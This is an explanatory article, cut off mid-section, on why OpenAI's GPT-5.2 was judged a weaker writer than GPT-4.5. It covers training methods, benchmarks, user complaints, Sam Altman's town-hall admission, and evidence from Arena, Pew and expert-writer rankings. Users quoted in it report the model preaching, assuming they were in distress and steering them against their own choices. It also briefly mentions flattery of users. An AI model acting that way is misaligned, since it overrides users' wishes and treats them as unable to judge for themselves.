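# Why GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5: OpenAI's admission, the competing explanations and what later models showed

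## GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and how they were trained

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The American company OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5.2 that December, both for use in its chatbot, ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 is far better at mathematics, programming and office work, but many users thought its prose was worse, and in January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Engineers call it a regression when a new version does worse at something than an older one.

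### From raw text to assistant

Companies train these models in two stages, and a pair of requests shows what each stage adds. One person wants a short letter asking a landlord to mend a boiler. Another wants a small piece of code, a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the median, the middle value. (The account here follows general practice in the field. OpenAI publishes little of its own recipe.)

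Pre-training comes first and takes the longest. The developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. For each prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the penalty. Nobody has to label the text as good or bad writing. The model learns to write letters to landlords and functions that compute a median because the collection contains many examples of both.

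The result is a base model, which is awkward to use. Given the prompt "Write a letter to my landlord about the boiler", it may write the letter. It may also add a second, similar exercise, as if the prompt came from a worksheet, since that is a plausible continuation too. Predicting text does not involve running code, so if asked for the function, the model will probably produce something that looks right but doesn't handle lists with an even number of entries, which have no single middle value.

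Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers. It learns, for example, to respond to a request for a letter by writing one. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a grader scores each one, and the software changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a program, a model trained on human ratings, or a language model following written instructions.

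Training a model to write the letter usually starts with preference ratings, in which a person reads two drafts and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a separate model to give the preferred draft a higher score. That model then grades new letters far faster than a human panel could. Training this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The median function can be graded by a program instead. The program runs the function on the list 3, 1, 2 and checks for 2, runs it on 1, 2, 3, 4 and checks for 2.5, and awards a point if both answers are right. A score that a program can compute this way is called a verifiable reward, and arithmetic problems with known answers can also provide one. A program can check that the letter has fewer than 150 words and mentions the boiler, but those checks miss most of what the landlord would notice.

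Some models, called reasoning models, get a further round of training that teaches them to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) explains that developers use reinforcement learning to teach a pre-trained model a sequence of logical steps that leads to a correct answer. On the median problem, such a model might work out that even-length lists need separate treatment, try an example and correct a mistake before writing the function. On the letter, it might list the facts to include, such as the date the boiler failed, and then draft. Writing these steps takes extra time and computing power for every question.

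### GPT-4.5: a model for conversation

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". The launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), described it as the company's largest and best model for chat and stated that it did not think before it responded. OpenAI wrote that talking to it felt more natural and that it was useful for "improving writing, programming, and solving practical problems". The company suggested that developers use it for writing help, coaching and brainstorming, and warned them that its size made it expensive to run.

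In one of the post's examples, a person has just failed a test. GPT-4.5 replies with a few sentences of sympathy and offers either to talk about it or to distract them. For contrast, OpenAI printed a second reply, a numbered list of six pieces of advice, from analysing what went wrong to focusing on the bigger picture. OpenAI used the comparison to argue that GPT-4.5 could distinguish between a person who wanted a conversation and one who wanted information.

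The measured advantage was smaller than that example suggests. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to those of GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, on 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of the queries in three sets. These figures don't measure prose alone, since a tester may prefer an answer because it is more accurate or more complete.

OpenAI (2025) outlined GPT-4.5's training in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. It extended pre-training further than it had for GPT-4o. In post-training, it combined supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback with new techniques that used data derived from smaller models, and it credited those techniques with the gains in nuance and natural conversation. Its internal testers found the model "warm, intuitive, and natural", and OpenAI listed improved writing among the advances over earlier models.

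Altman said in his announcement that GPT-4.5 was the first AI that had felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, but he warned, in words quoted by Kahn, that it "isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks" (standard tests on which developers compare models). On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI reported 36.7% for GPT-4.5 and 87.3% for o3-mini, a reasoning model it already offered. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the scores were 38.0% and 61.0%. GPT-4.5 did better on another coding test, SWE-Lancer Diamond, scoring 32.6% against o3-mini's 10.8%.

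Altman had also said, two weeks before the launch, that this would be the company's last model without chain-of-thought reasoning, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### GPT-5.2: a model for work

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten days after Altman declared a "code red" inside the company under pressure from Google's new Gemini 3. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), focused on professional work from its first line. OpenAI wrote that it had designed the model to create more economic value and that it was now better with spreadsheets, presentations, code, images, long documents, tools and projects with many steps.

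It came in three versions. Instant was the fast one for everyday questions. Thinking reasoned before answering and was meant for harder tasks, such as coding or planning. Pro took longest and was for difficult questions where a better answer justified the wait. Nearly all the scores OpenAI published at launch belong to Thinking:

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
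|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce work such as slides, spreadsheets and schedules from 44 occupations; expert judges compared it with a professional's | 70.9% wins or ties | 38.8% (GPT-5) |
| Investment banking tasks (OpenAI's own) | Build the financial spreadsheets a junior analyst builds | 68.4% | 59.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve realistic problems in existing software, in four programming languages | 55.6% | 50.8% |
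| SWE-bench Verified | Solve software problems in one language, Python | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| Tau2-bench Telecom | Settle customer-support cases with software tools and a simulated customer | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 92.4% | 88.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | Solve expert-level mathematics | 40.3% | 31.0% |
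| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation | 52.9% | 17.6% |

These figures date from December 2025, and later models have passed several of them. GPT-4.5, released less than ten months earlier, had scored 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, less than half of GPT-5.2's result. Outside testers also ranked GPT-5.2 high. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it scored 73 on an index of ten benchmarks, level with Gemini 3 Pro and three points above GPT-5.1.

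The GDPval figure of 70.9% includes ties. GPT-5.2 Thinking clearly beat the professional in 49.8% of comparisons, and the other 21 points or so are draws. GDPval is also the only test in the table in which the quality of the writing could have counted for much, because the judges looked at whole pieces of work, though they were also judging layout, arithmetic and advice. OpenAI's full list of launch results covers professional tasks, coding, factual accuracy, long documents, vision, tool use, academic questions and abstract puzzles, but has no score for prose.

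OpenAI wrote only briefly about GPT-5.2's prose, and mostly about the Instant version. It said Instant brought "clear improvements" in technical writing, translation, how-to guides and answers to requests for information, and kept the warmer tone of GPT-5.1 Instant. It reported that early testers had noticed clearer explanations that put the key information first. It also said ChatGPT users would find the new models "more structured, more reliable, and still enjoyable to talk to". In these remarks, OpenAI did not mention stories, essays or letters, or compare the new models with GPT-4.5.

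OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-5.2. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, the company withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and methods, and said only that it had made improvements "across the board, including in pretraining". OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that the company trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

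OpenAI disclosed more in July 2026 in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), a filing that European Union law requires. The company put the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, including web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and other writing. Some of it was synthetic text generated by earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and models in the GPT-4 family. OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. The filing describes GPT-5.2 as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior model. It gives no parameter count and doesn't break down the data by training stage, so it doesn't show how much of the effort went into prose.

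### Which GPT-5.2?

People who complain that "GPT-5.2 writes badly" may have used any of several versions, but most probably used Instant. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that, from launch day, free users got Instant by default and had to select Thinking from a menu. When OpenAI released Instant's successor in March 2026, it called the line ChatGPT's most-used model (*GPT-5.3 Instant*, 2026). VentureBeat also listed Instant as the version for daily tasks like writing and translation.

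Instant and Thinking can differ in quality as well as speed. OpenAI tested them separately for the system card. On one safety test, which uses prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, Thinking did better than its predecessor and Instant did worse than its own. The release could also have improved one version's prose and worsened the other's, so a complaint about Instant should not be counted against Thinking without separate evidence.

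The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* describes Instant as the model without reasoning steps, although Altman had forecast that GPT-4.5 would be the last of that kind. But OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 Instant "light adaptive reasoning" for tougher questions a month before, so Instant may not have been purely a reasoning or a non-reasoning model.

In OpenAI's programming interface for software developers, the name gpt-5.2 meant Thinking, and Instant was called gpt-5.2-chat-latest. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, the setting for how much gpt-5.2 reasons before it answers was "none" by default. OpenAI had run most of its launch tests at the highest setting, whereas a developer who asked for a letter without changing the default was using the same model with its reasoning switched off.

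The guide also describes GPT-5.2 as generally more concise than GPT-5.1 and gives developers sample instructions for controlling length. One tells the model to avoid long narrative paragraphs and prefer compact bullets and short sections, so a product that used it would have produced choppy prose because of the instruction.

OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT's models without renaming them. On 10 January 2026, it reduced the time Thinking spent on answers at two settings. It also accidentally reduced the time at a third setting, Extended, and corrected this on 4 February. On 22 January, it rewrote the standing instructions for Instant's personality to make it more conversational, and on 10 February it updated Instant again to make its tone more measured. When Altman took questions on 26 January, Instant's new instructions were four days old, and Extended had been spending less time on answers than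 intended for more than two weeks. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.5 can no longer be compared side by side in ChatGPT because OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 on 12 June 2026 and GPT-4.5 two weeks later.

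## What users complained of and what Altman answered

Complaints about GPT-5.2 appeared within a day of its release. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* (2025) quotes a popular Reddit comment that called the model "too corporate" and a step backwards from GPT-5.1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published the largest collection of reactions in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. He asked his readers for their opinions, printed every reply he found productive, favourable or not, and added reactions from elsewhere that stood out.

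Most of these users were comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, which was a month old, or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They hardly mentioned GPT-4.5, the model Altman was later asked about. A user could find GPT-5.2 duller than GPT-5.1 without having a view on how it compared with GPT-4.5.

### The complaints

Some users found GPT-5.2's explanations hard to follow. Aladdin Kumar, one of the people Mowshowitz quotes, reported that the model would stop mid-sentence to say something was wrong, check it and continue. Kumar found the reply to "explain this answer" convoluted but the reply to "walk me through your thought process" wonderful, so the problem depended partly on how the request was worded. Another user, Nostream, complained that the answers had more mathematics and complexity than before, in a style that seemed to be "trying to sound smart and authoritative". Nostream also found the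 answers shorter than GPT-5.1's, and another user, Anko, thought the brevity sometimes hurt deeper analyses.

Other users got answers that were far too long and mostly in lists. Allie K. Miller, an AI entrepreneur, wrote on X that "a simple question turned into 58 bullets and numbered points", as VentureBeat reported. She admired the model's analysis and thought its explanations were deeper than she was used to, but she objected to the formatting and to a default voice she found a little more rigid.

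Matt Shumer, who runs HyperWriteAI and had been testing the model since 25 November, had the same problem. *My GPT-5.2 Review* (Shumer, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 often gave him a bulleted list where a few clear paragraphs would have been better. He could avoid this by asking for flowing prose or showing the model a sample of the style he wanted, but he expected that people who typed a casual request would get bullets. Such lists can be hard to read even when every item is accurate, since they usually leave out connecting words like "because" and "although", and the reader has to work out how the points relate.

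Users objected most often to the tone. "Boring", "robotic" and "corporate" recur in both collections, and one of Mowshowitz's users called Instant "colorless". A user on OpenAI's own forum made a milder complaint in the post *The model is getting better technically, but worse experientially*, writing that the answers themselves were not bad but the conversation was "much drier and more limited than before".

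Ryan Pream, another user in Mowshowitz's collection, saw very little personality in GPT-5.2 but still recommended it to anyone who wanted the best answer with minimal fluff, though Pream preferred GPT-5.1 for brainstorming. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage rated GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 as tied for flattering users the least. Mowshowitz suspected that the lack of flattery and the dislike of GPT-5.2's personality were connected.

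Users also complained that GPT-5.2 preached. One compared it to a "bad-faith cop and overzealous therapist" and said it tried to steer people without regard for their own choices. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* quotes phrases that annoyed people, including "First of all — you're not broken" and reminders to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling". People objected to the model's assumption that they were in distress, not to the clarity of its writing. Users who had only wanted information said it made them feel "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. The article appeared in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and itself criticised the older model's tone.

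The evidence that translation got worse is thin. In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, an article for the news site Futurism, Wilkins takes the claim from a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta. It contradicts OpenAI, which had listed translation among Instant's clear improvements, and Wilkins gives no sample that would settle the matter. Gupta also complained of a flatter tone, a much weaker instant mode, and answers about contracts and other long documents that forgot earlier details or contradicted themselves. The problems with long documents are failures of accuracy rather than style.

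Users disagreed about GPT-5.2's creative writing. Shumer asked it for a 200-page book and got one as a PDF, but the pages were weak and short. He was still impressed, because other models usually refused to try or offered an outline. Several users preferred GPT-5.1 for creative writing in *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, an OpenAI forum thread from after the town hall. A commenter on Messina's page *GPT-5.2*, on the product-listing site Product Hunt, called the new model quite good at creative writing compared with GPT-5.1. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that it could produce a poem in Spanish as good as the median Pablo Neruda poem. Daniel Waldman replied that an attempt he looked at was below Neruda's median.

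### How far the posts represent users

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and these complaints came from a few dozen of them. John-Anthony Disotto of TechRadar said the critics might be a vocal minority, since unhappy people are more likely to post. He also doubted that anyone could have used the model enough in one day to judge it so harshly. ChatGPT's users had also disliked GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025, so much that OpenAI reversed many of the changes.

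Mowshowitz's sample is skewed differently. His readers follow AI closely and many write software, so they said more about code than about letters or essays. He found the reaction "remarkably muted" and attributed this to fatigue with new models. Neither collection was a random sample, and nobody counted the satisfied users who stayed silent. The posts are therefore good evidence of what kinds of thing annoyed people, but we can't use them to estimate what share of users felt that way.

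Several reviewers who looked at the writing were fairly positive. Shumer thought the style was somewhat better than GPT-5.1's, apart from the bullet points, but slightly worse than Opus 4.5's. The newsletter company Every tested the model on 50 writing requests from users of its own writing tool. GPT-5.2 scored 74% and Opus 4.5 scored 80%, according to Every's *Vibe Check*. Every also found GPT-5.2 less prone to the overused "It's not X, it's Y" construction. None of these comparisons included GPT-4.5.

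Karo Zieminski defended the model in *ChatGPT 5.2*, arguing that the internet's verdict was mostly wrong and that GPT-5.2 was more likely to admit it did not know something. This "looks weaker, until you rely on it", Zieminski wrote. Even if that is right about reliability, it does not answer the complaints about prose.

In a later comment on Hacker News, in a discussion also available on the designer Brian Lovin's website, a former regular user complained that ChatGPT produced headings, bullets and numbered lists even when asked for prose. The user had returned after a break and found the language "surprisingly offputting", but could not say whether the model had got worse or they were no longer used to reading it.

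### The question at the town hall

Benzinga reported that Altman announced the town hall on X as an experiment with a new format and invited developers to send questions beforehand. It streamed live on YouTube at 4 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 26 January 2026. OpenAI's forum page for the recording, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, describes it as a chance for "builders from across the AI ecosystem" to question him. The session lasted about an hour, and one question was about writing quality.

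Three accounts cover the exchange in some detail. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes the main sentences of Altman's answer in the original English. Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026) summarises the whole session and quotes a few phrases. The fullest is Wallstreetcn's *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026), a near-complete transcript translated into Chinese and back into English. ("Ultraman" is Altman, whose name is written in Chinese the same way as the Japanese superhero's.) The transcript's wording is therefore not Altman's own, but it gives the order of his argument and includes points the English reports leave out.

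The questioner was Ben Hylak, chief technology officer of Raindrop. (Wallstreetcn spells his surname "Hilac".) He asked how Altman thought about specialised and general models, a broader question than most reports suggest, and offered writing as an example. He said GPT-4.5 was the first model he had felt was really good at writing, whereas people on X had lately been calling GPT-5's writing in ChatGPT clunky and hard to read. He granted that GPT-5 was better at using tools and at reasoning through intermediate steps, but its abilities seemed to him to have become uneven, much stronger in programming than in writing.

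In the transcript, Hylak asks about GPT-5 and Altman answers about GPT-5.2. Stellar Moments also reports the question as being about GPT-5, while Search Engine Journal describes it as feedback on GPT-5.2. Hylak was probably using "GPT-5" loosely for whatever ChatGPT was then running, since GPT-5.2 had been the default for more than six weeks. In that case, the difference is small. If he meant the whole line since August 2025, Altman conceded a complaint about all of those models, but his explanation of where the effort had gone covers only GPT-5.2.

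Wallstreetcn took the wide reading in its summary, writing that Altman admitted the entire GPT-5 series was lopsided and said OpenAI would go back to making general-purpose models. Its transcript doesn't support that, since Altman says he believes in general-purpose models but doesn't say OpenAI had given them up.

### The answer

Altman began by admitting, "I think we just screwed that up." He said future versions of GPT-5.x would "hopefully" be much better at writing than GPT-4.5, and then explained what had happened.

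Altman said, in remarks quoted by Search Engine Journal, that OpenAI had decided, "I think for good reason", to put most of its effort on GPT-5.2 into "intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering, that kind of thing". This makes the "accidentally" in Futurism's headline misleading. OpenAI may not have meant to make the prose worse, but it did choose to put its effort elsewhere. In January Altman apologised for the result but still thought the decision had been right.

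Altman then said OpenAI had to choose because it had "limited bandwidth", and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". Some accounts took "bandwidth" to mean computing power. It can mean that, but in an office it usually means people's time and attention, and Altman didn't specify. A company short of staff time could assign more people to writing, whereas one short of computing power would have to buy more or take some from another project.

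Wilkins took Altman's admission of neglect as a sign that skill in one area might start to come at the expense of others, and asked whether leading models could go on improving at everything. Altman had described a less worrying problem, in which a team spends its time on code and has less left for prose. He did not say that training a model on code makes its prose worse, which may also be true but would need other evidence.

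Altman then answered Hylak's question. He said he expected the future to belong mostly to "very good general purpose models", and he thought a model built for coding should "write well, too". According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, he gave the example of a user who asks for a complete application. That user needs code that runs, but also wants the text inside the application to be good. The user would also like the model to communicate clearly during the work and have a thoughtful, sharp personality. On this view, even a company that cared only about programmers would have a reason to improve its models' writing.

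Altman also thought that OpenAI could do all this in a single model, because intelligence is "a surprisingly fungible thing", a phrase that Stellar Moments quotes. Fungible means interchangeable, so the idea is that a model can use ability gained on one kind of task for another.

Altman's claim that intelligence is fungible is hard to reconcile with his admission. If it were fully fungible, the large gains in mathematics and programming should have carried over into GPT-5.2's prose, and by his own account they had not done so enough. He may have meant only that one model can be good at everything if somebody works on each part. That weaker claim fits with what he said about neglect, and it implies that writing would not improve automatically as the models became more intelligent.

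### What he promised

Altman promised only that "future versions" would "hopefully" be "much better" at writing than GPT-4.5. He named no test for this and did not commit the next release to any improvement. Search Engine Journal reports that he gave no timeline, so the dates that appear on some sites are not his. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, the closest he came to a timeline was saying that OpenAI would try to catch up quickly in other areas. He also said that this was a particularly important time to push on coding, so the priority that had produced GPT-5.2's prose was still in place when he apologised for it.

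He also reportedly narrowed what he meant by good writing. Stellar Moments and the transcript both report that he meant clear thought, not beautiful prose, though neither quotes that contrast directly in his original English. By that definition, Kumar's convoluted explanations were bad writing, and Miller's 58 bullets probably were too. A lifeless short story might not be, because a dull story can still be clear. "You're not broken" easily meets the standard of clarity. A flat, corporate tone is harder to classify. Altman said he wanted a model with some personality, but he was talking about working with a coding model, and clear thought does not require personality.

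By this definition, a later model could beat GPT-4.5 by explaining things far more clearly, even if it lacked the warmth and naturalness that OpenAI's testers had liked. Altman could then say he had kept his word, although some people still preferred the old model. By one reviewer's account, part of GPT-5.2 was already close to what Altman described. The reviewer, Shumer, sometimes chose GPT-5.2 Pro over Opus 4.5 for tasks that involved a lot of writing because its message was often clearer and better structured, though its prose could be rougher.

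## Whether the prose got worse or readers tired of it

In July 2026, six months after Altman's apology, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon argued that earlier models had not written any better. On this view, heavy chatbot users have seen the same mannerisms so often that they now find them grating. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued that readers would have admired the same text five years earlier.

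Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator thinks the prose got worse. In a call for new companies, which Fogarty (2026) reprints in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, he tells readers "You're not just imagining it" and describes current models as more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He gives no measurements, though, and he has some incentive to believe in the problem because he is looking for startups to fix it.

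### How readers could tire of the same prose

Reader fatigue could plausibly make a model seem worse even if its text stayed the same, because readers notice stylistic tics only through repetition. A stylistic tic is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model uses far more often than human writers do. A sentence such as "It's not just a boiler, it's the heart of your home" does little harm the first time, but someone who reads thirty chatbot answers a day will soon see the pattern coming, and then it spoils answers that would have pleased a newcomer.

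Reader fatigue would have made GPT-4.5 seem better by comparison, because people first tried it in early 2025, when they had read less chatbot prose. They may also be comparing the best answers they remember from it with ordinary recent answers from newer models.

People do encounter far more of this prose than they used to. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center ran 490,000 English-language webpages through Open Pangram, a program that looks for statistical signs of AI authorship. A public archive had saved the pages between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample of 10,000 pages, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third. Around half of American adults also told Pew that they use chatbots, and 24% of all adults said they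 use them daily.

The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages as AI-written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were presumably written by people. That error is small compared with the later figures. Exposure also depends on what a person reads, since about 9% of .com pages in the 2026 samples showed signs of AI authorship, compared with only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

Bestvater and colleagues then counted some well-known tics on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The figures are uses per 10,000 words:

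| Feature | First half of 2023 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 6.30 | 11.19 |
| Oxford commas (a comma before the "and" that ends a list) | 34.04 | 48.35 | 55.51 |
| AI-typical words, such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.94 | 24.79 | 26.02 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 2.52 | 2.36 |

Every row supports roon's argument over the full three years. The evidence is weaker if the comparison starts at the middle column, the first half of 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. From then until the first half of 2026, when people were complaining about GPT-5.2, em dashes became 78% more common, but AI-typical words rose by only 5% and the "not just X" construction became slightly rarer. The share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship rose from 5.5% to 9.4% over the same period, so readers saw more machine-written text, but most of its well-known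 tics had already spread by the time GPT-4.5 was a few months old.

Pew's findings also call for caution because its list of AI-typical words includes ordinary ones like "key", "essential" and "significant", whose frequency could change with the subjects people write about. The study covered only webpages, so it did not measure what people read in chat windows or whether they minded it.

Ball's argument has a different weakness. Readers in 2021 would probably have admired GPT-5.2's prose, but they would have admired GPT-4.5's too, because almost any fluent machine writing was astonishing then. To compare the two models, we would need to know which one's prose those readers would have preferred.

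The timing of the complaints is also hard to explain by fatigue alone. The first ones came within a day of GPT-5.2's release, too soon for users to have grown tired of its style. They may have disliked the change, or they may have noticed that the prose had got worse.

### Blind votes by users

A fair comparison needs the same person to judge both models. If someone reads answers from both in one sitting, without knowing which model wrote which, their general weariness with chatbots should lower their ratings of both equally.

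Arena, a website earlier known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects such comparisons on a very large scale. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single number for its strength, chosen so that the differences between the numbers match the votes as well as possible. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

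$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance. A lead of 40 points means about 56%, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. To find the margin of error, Arena repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamplings of the votes, according to CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, which advises treating two neighbouring models as tied if each rating is uncertain by six points.

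Soon after its launch, GPT-4.5 topped LMArena's creative-writing category, as Neowin reported in *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. It also led the ranking with "style control", which tries to remove the advantage a model gets from longer answers and heavier formatting. In October 2025, eight months after its release, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* still showed it tied for first overall for text, with a rating of 1441 from 14,644 votes.

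Arena is also where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 can be compared directly on creative writing. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 1,508,322 votes on 425 models in that category, and OpenAI's older models stood as follows:

| Model | Creative-writing rank |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 83 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March 2025 version | 92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 138 |
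| GPT-5.2 (High) | 145 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 163 |

"High" means that the model ran at a high reasoning setting. GPT-4.5 fell from first to 71st mostly because many newer models have joined since, but it ranks 74 places above GPT-5.2 (High), as we would expect if the prose had got worse. GPT-5.1 (High) also ranks 62 places above GPT-5.2 (High), which fits the same explanation. OpenAI released those two models a month apart, so voters had very little time to grow more tired of chatbots.

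Ranks alone don't show how far apart two models are in quality. At the top of the same list, only 43 points separate the first and fifteenth models, which implies that voters would prefer the first in about 56 of every 100 contests between them. A difference of 74 places in the crowded middle could be a clear gap in quality or a fairly modest one.

The version matters too. GPT-5.2 (High) is the Thinking model, so its rank says little about Instant, the one most ChatGPT users knew.

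The result is slightly different in ratings for all kinds of request, where GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.5 seem to have scored about the same. In February 2026, AIgazine reported that an updated version of GPT-5.2's chat model had reached 1478 after about 2,300 votes, 40 points above "the earlier GPT-5.2 version". The earlier version was therefore at about 1438, close to GPT-4.5's 1441 in October. The comparison is rough, since ratings shift as new models and votes come in, and AIgazine is not a strong source. But if the figures are about right, voters found the two models equally good overall, even though some of the requests were for code and reasoning, where GPT-5.2 was far stronger. Something else about its answers must then have lost it votes, and the prose is an obvious candidate.

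Anyone can vote on Arena, and voters choose their own requests, so the sample resembles ordinary use more than a laboratory test does. But Surge AI, which runs a rival ranking, objects that voters often spend only a few seconds comparing two answers and reward polished formatting and a confident tone. A story can then win despite a continuity error, such as a hero who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair.

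Arena voters also compare only two answers at a time, and it would take many answers from one model for a tic to become annoying. But voters who are already tired of a tic can vote against the model that uses it most. Blind voting controls for weariness with chatbots in general but not for weariness with one model's habits, so the November ranks weaken roon's argument but don't refute it.

### Blind comparison by professional writers

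Surge AI built its own ranking, *Hemingway-bench*, to get slower and more expert judgements. The judges are screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons, marking each answer for overall quality and on eight narrower points such as coherence, verbosity and humour. Many prompts are things people really ask for, like a bedtime story or an email to a landlord. Others are deliberately hard, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry.

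Surge AI's judges thought GPT-5.2 competent and a little dull. Surge AI describes the chat version (Instant in ChatGPT) as solid for practical everyday writing and "not flashy", and the developer version as excellent at emails and marketing copy but weaker at more creative tasks. In the spring 2026 ranking in Surge AI's *Leaderboards*, the chat version scored 1029 (95% interval 1010 to 1048), the developer version scored 990 (967 to 1013), and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 1093 (1072 to 1114). By August the two GPT-5.2 scores had fallen to 991 and 955. The model's prose had not changed, but the ratings are relative and stronger competitors had joined the ranking.

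The chat version led GPT-5.2 (High) on Arena by 39 points in spring and 36 in August. The intervals overlapped slightly both times, so the difference is likely but not certain. Still, it gives reason to suspect that GPT-5.2 (High)'s score understates how well ChatGPT's everyday model wrote.

One published example suggests what the judges liked. A woman asks for a text message to her children's father, whom she is leaving. Her request is furious and full of insults, and she compares him with his friend Mark. GPT-5.2's chat version wrote four calm paragraphs that left out the insults and Mark, said she was leaving that day, and asked for distance. The judge praised the message as "clear, firm and honest", though someone who had complained about GPT-5.2's corporate tone might have found it too tidy for a person in that state. GPT-5.2 also won a second published example, a thank-you speech to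 a school, where the judge disliked the other model's piled-up metaphors. Both wins were against weak models, which ranked last and third from last of the 35 in August.

Hemingway-bench can't show whether OpenAI's prose got worse, because GPT-4.5 is not among those 35 models. Nor is any other OpenAI model older than GPT-5.2. Surge AI's writers placed GPT-5.2 below the best models of its own time, which a model could be even if it wrote better than everything before it. (Surge AI also sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert human judgement beats the cheaper kinds.)

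### Model judges

A language model can mark thousands of stories overnight, and several writing tests use one as a judge. The best known is EQ-Bench Creative Writing. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times, for a total of 96 pieces. The judge scores them against a list of criteria and compares pieces from different models in pairs.

Language models used as judges have rated GPT-5.2 much higher than people have. At its launch, Mowshowitz was somewhat surprised that it had come third on EQ-Bench. In April 2026 it came fifth of 23 in a separate contest, in which several language models compare pairs of short stories that must include the same ten elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a tone. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 had a rating of 3.04 (95% interval 2.54 to 3.49), statistically level with the models in third and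 fourth place. GPT-4.5 was not in the contest.

The same contest ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro 15th, while Surge AI's writers ranked it first that spring. The tests used different prompts as well as different judges. The contest required stories to include ten set elements, which probably favors models that follow instructions closely, while Surge AI's prompts also cover speeches and emails. Even so, the two rankings probably don't both measure the same thing well. Surge AI found that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, below the roughly 50% expected by chance.

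A model judge scores each story with no memory of earlier ones, so if the same judge scored GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 on the same prompts, fatigue couldn't explain a difference in the scores. But a judge that disagrees so often with professional writers wouldn't reliably show which model wrote better.

### Counting tics

Another approach is to count features of the text instead of using judges, because a reader's fatigue doesn't change the count. If two models answer the same prompts and one uses a phrase far more often, the text has changed.

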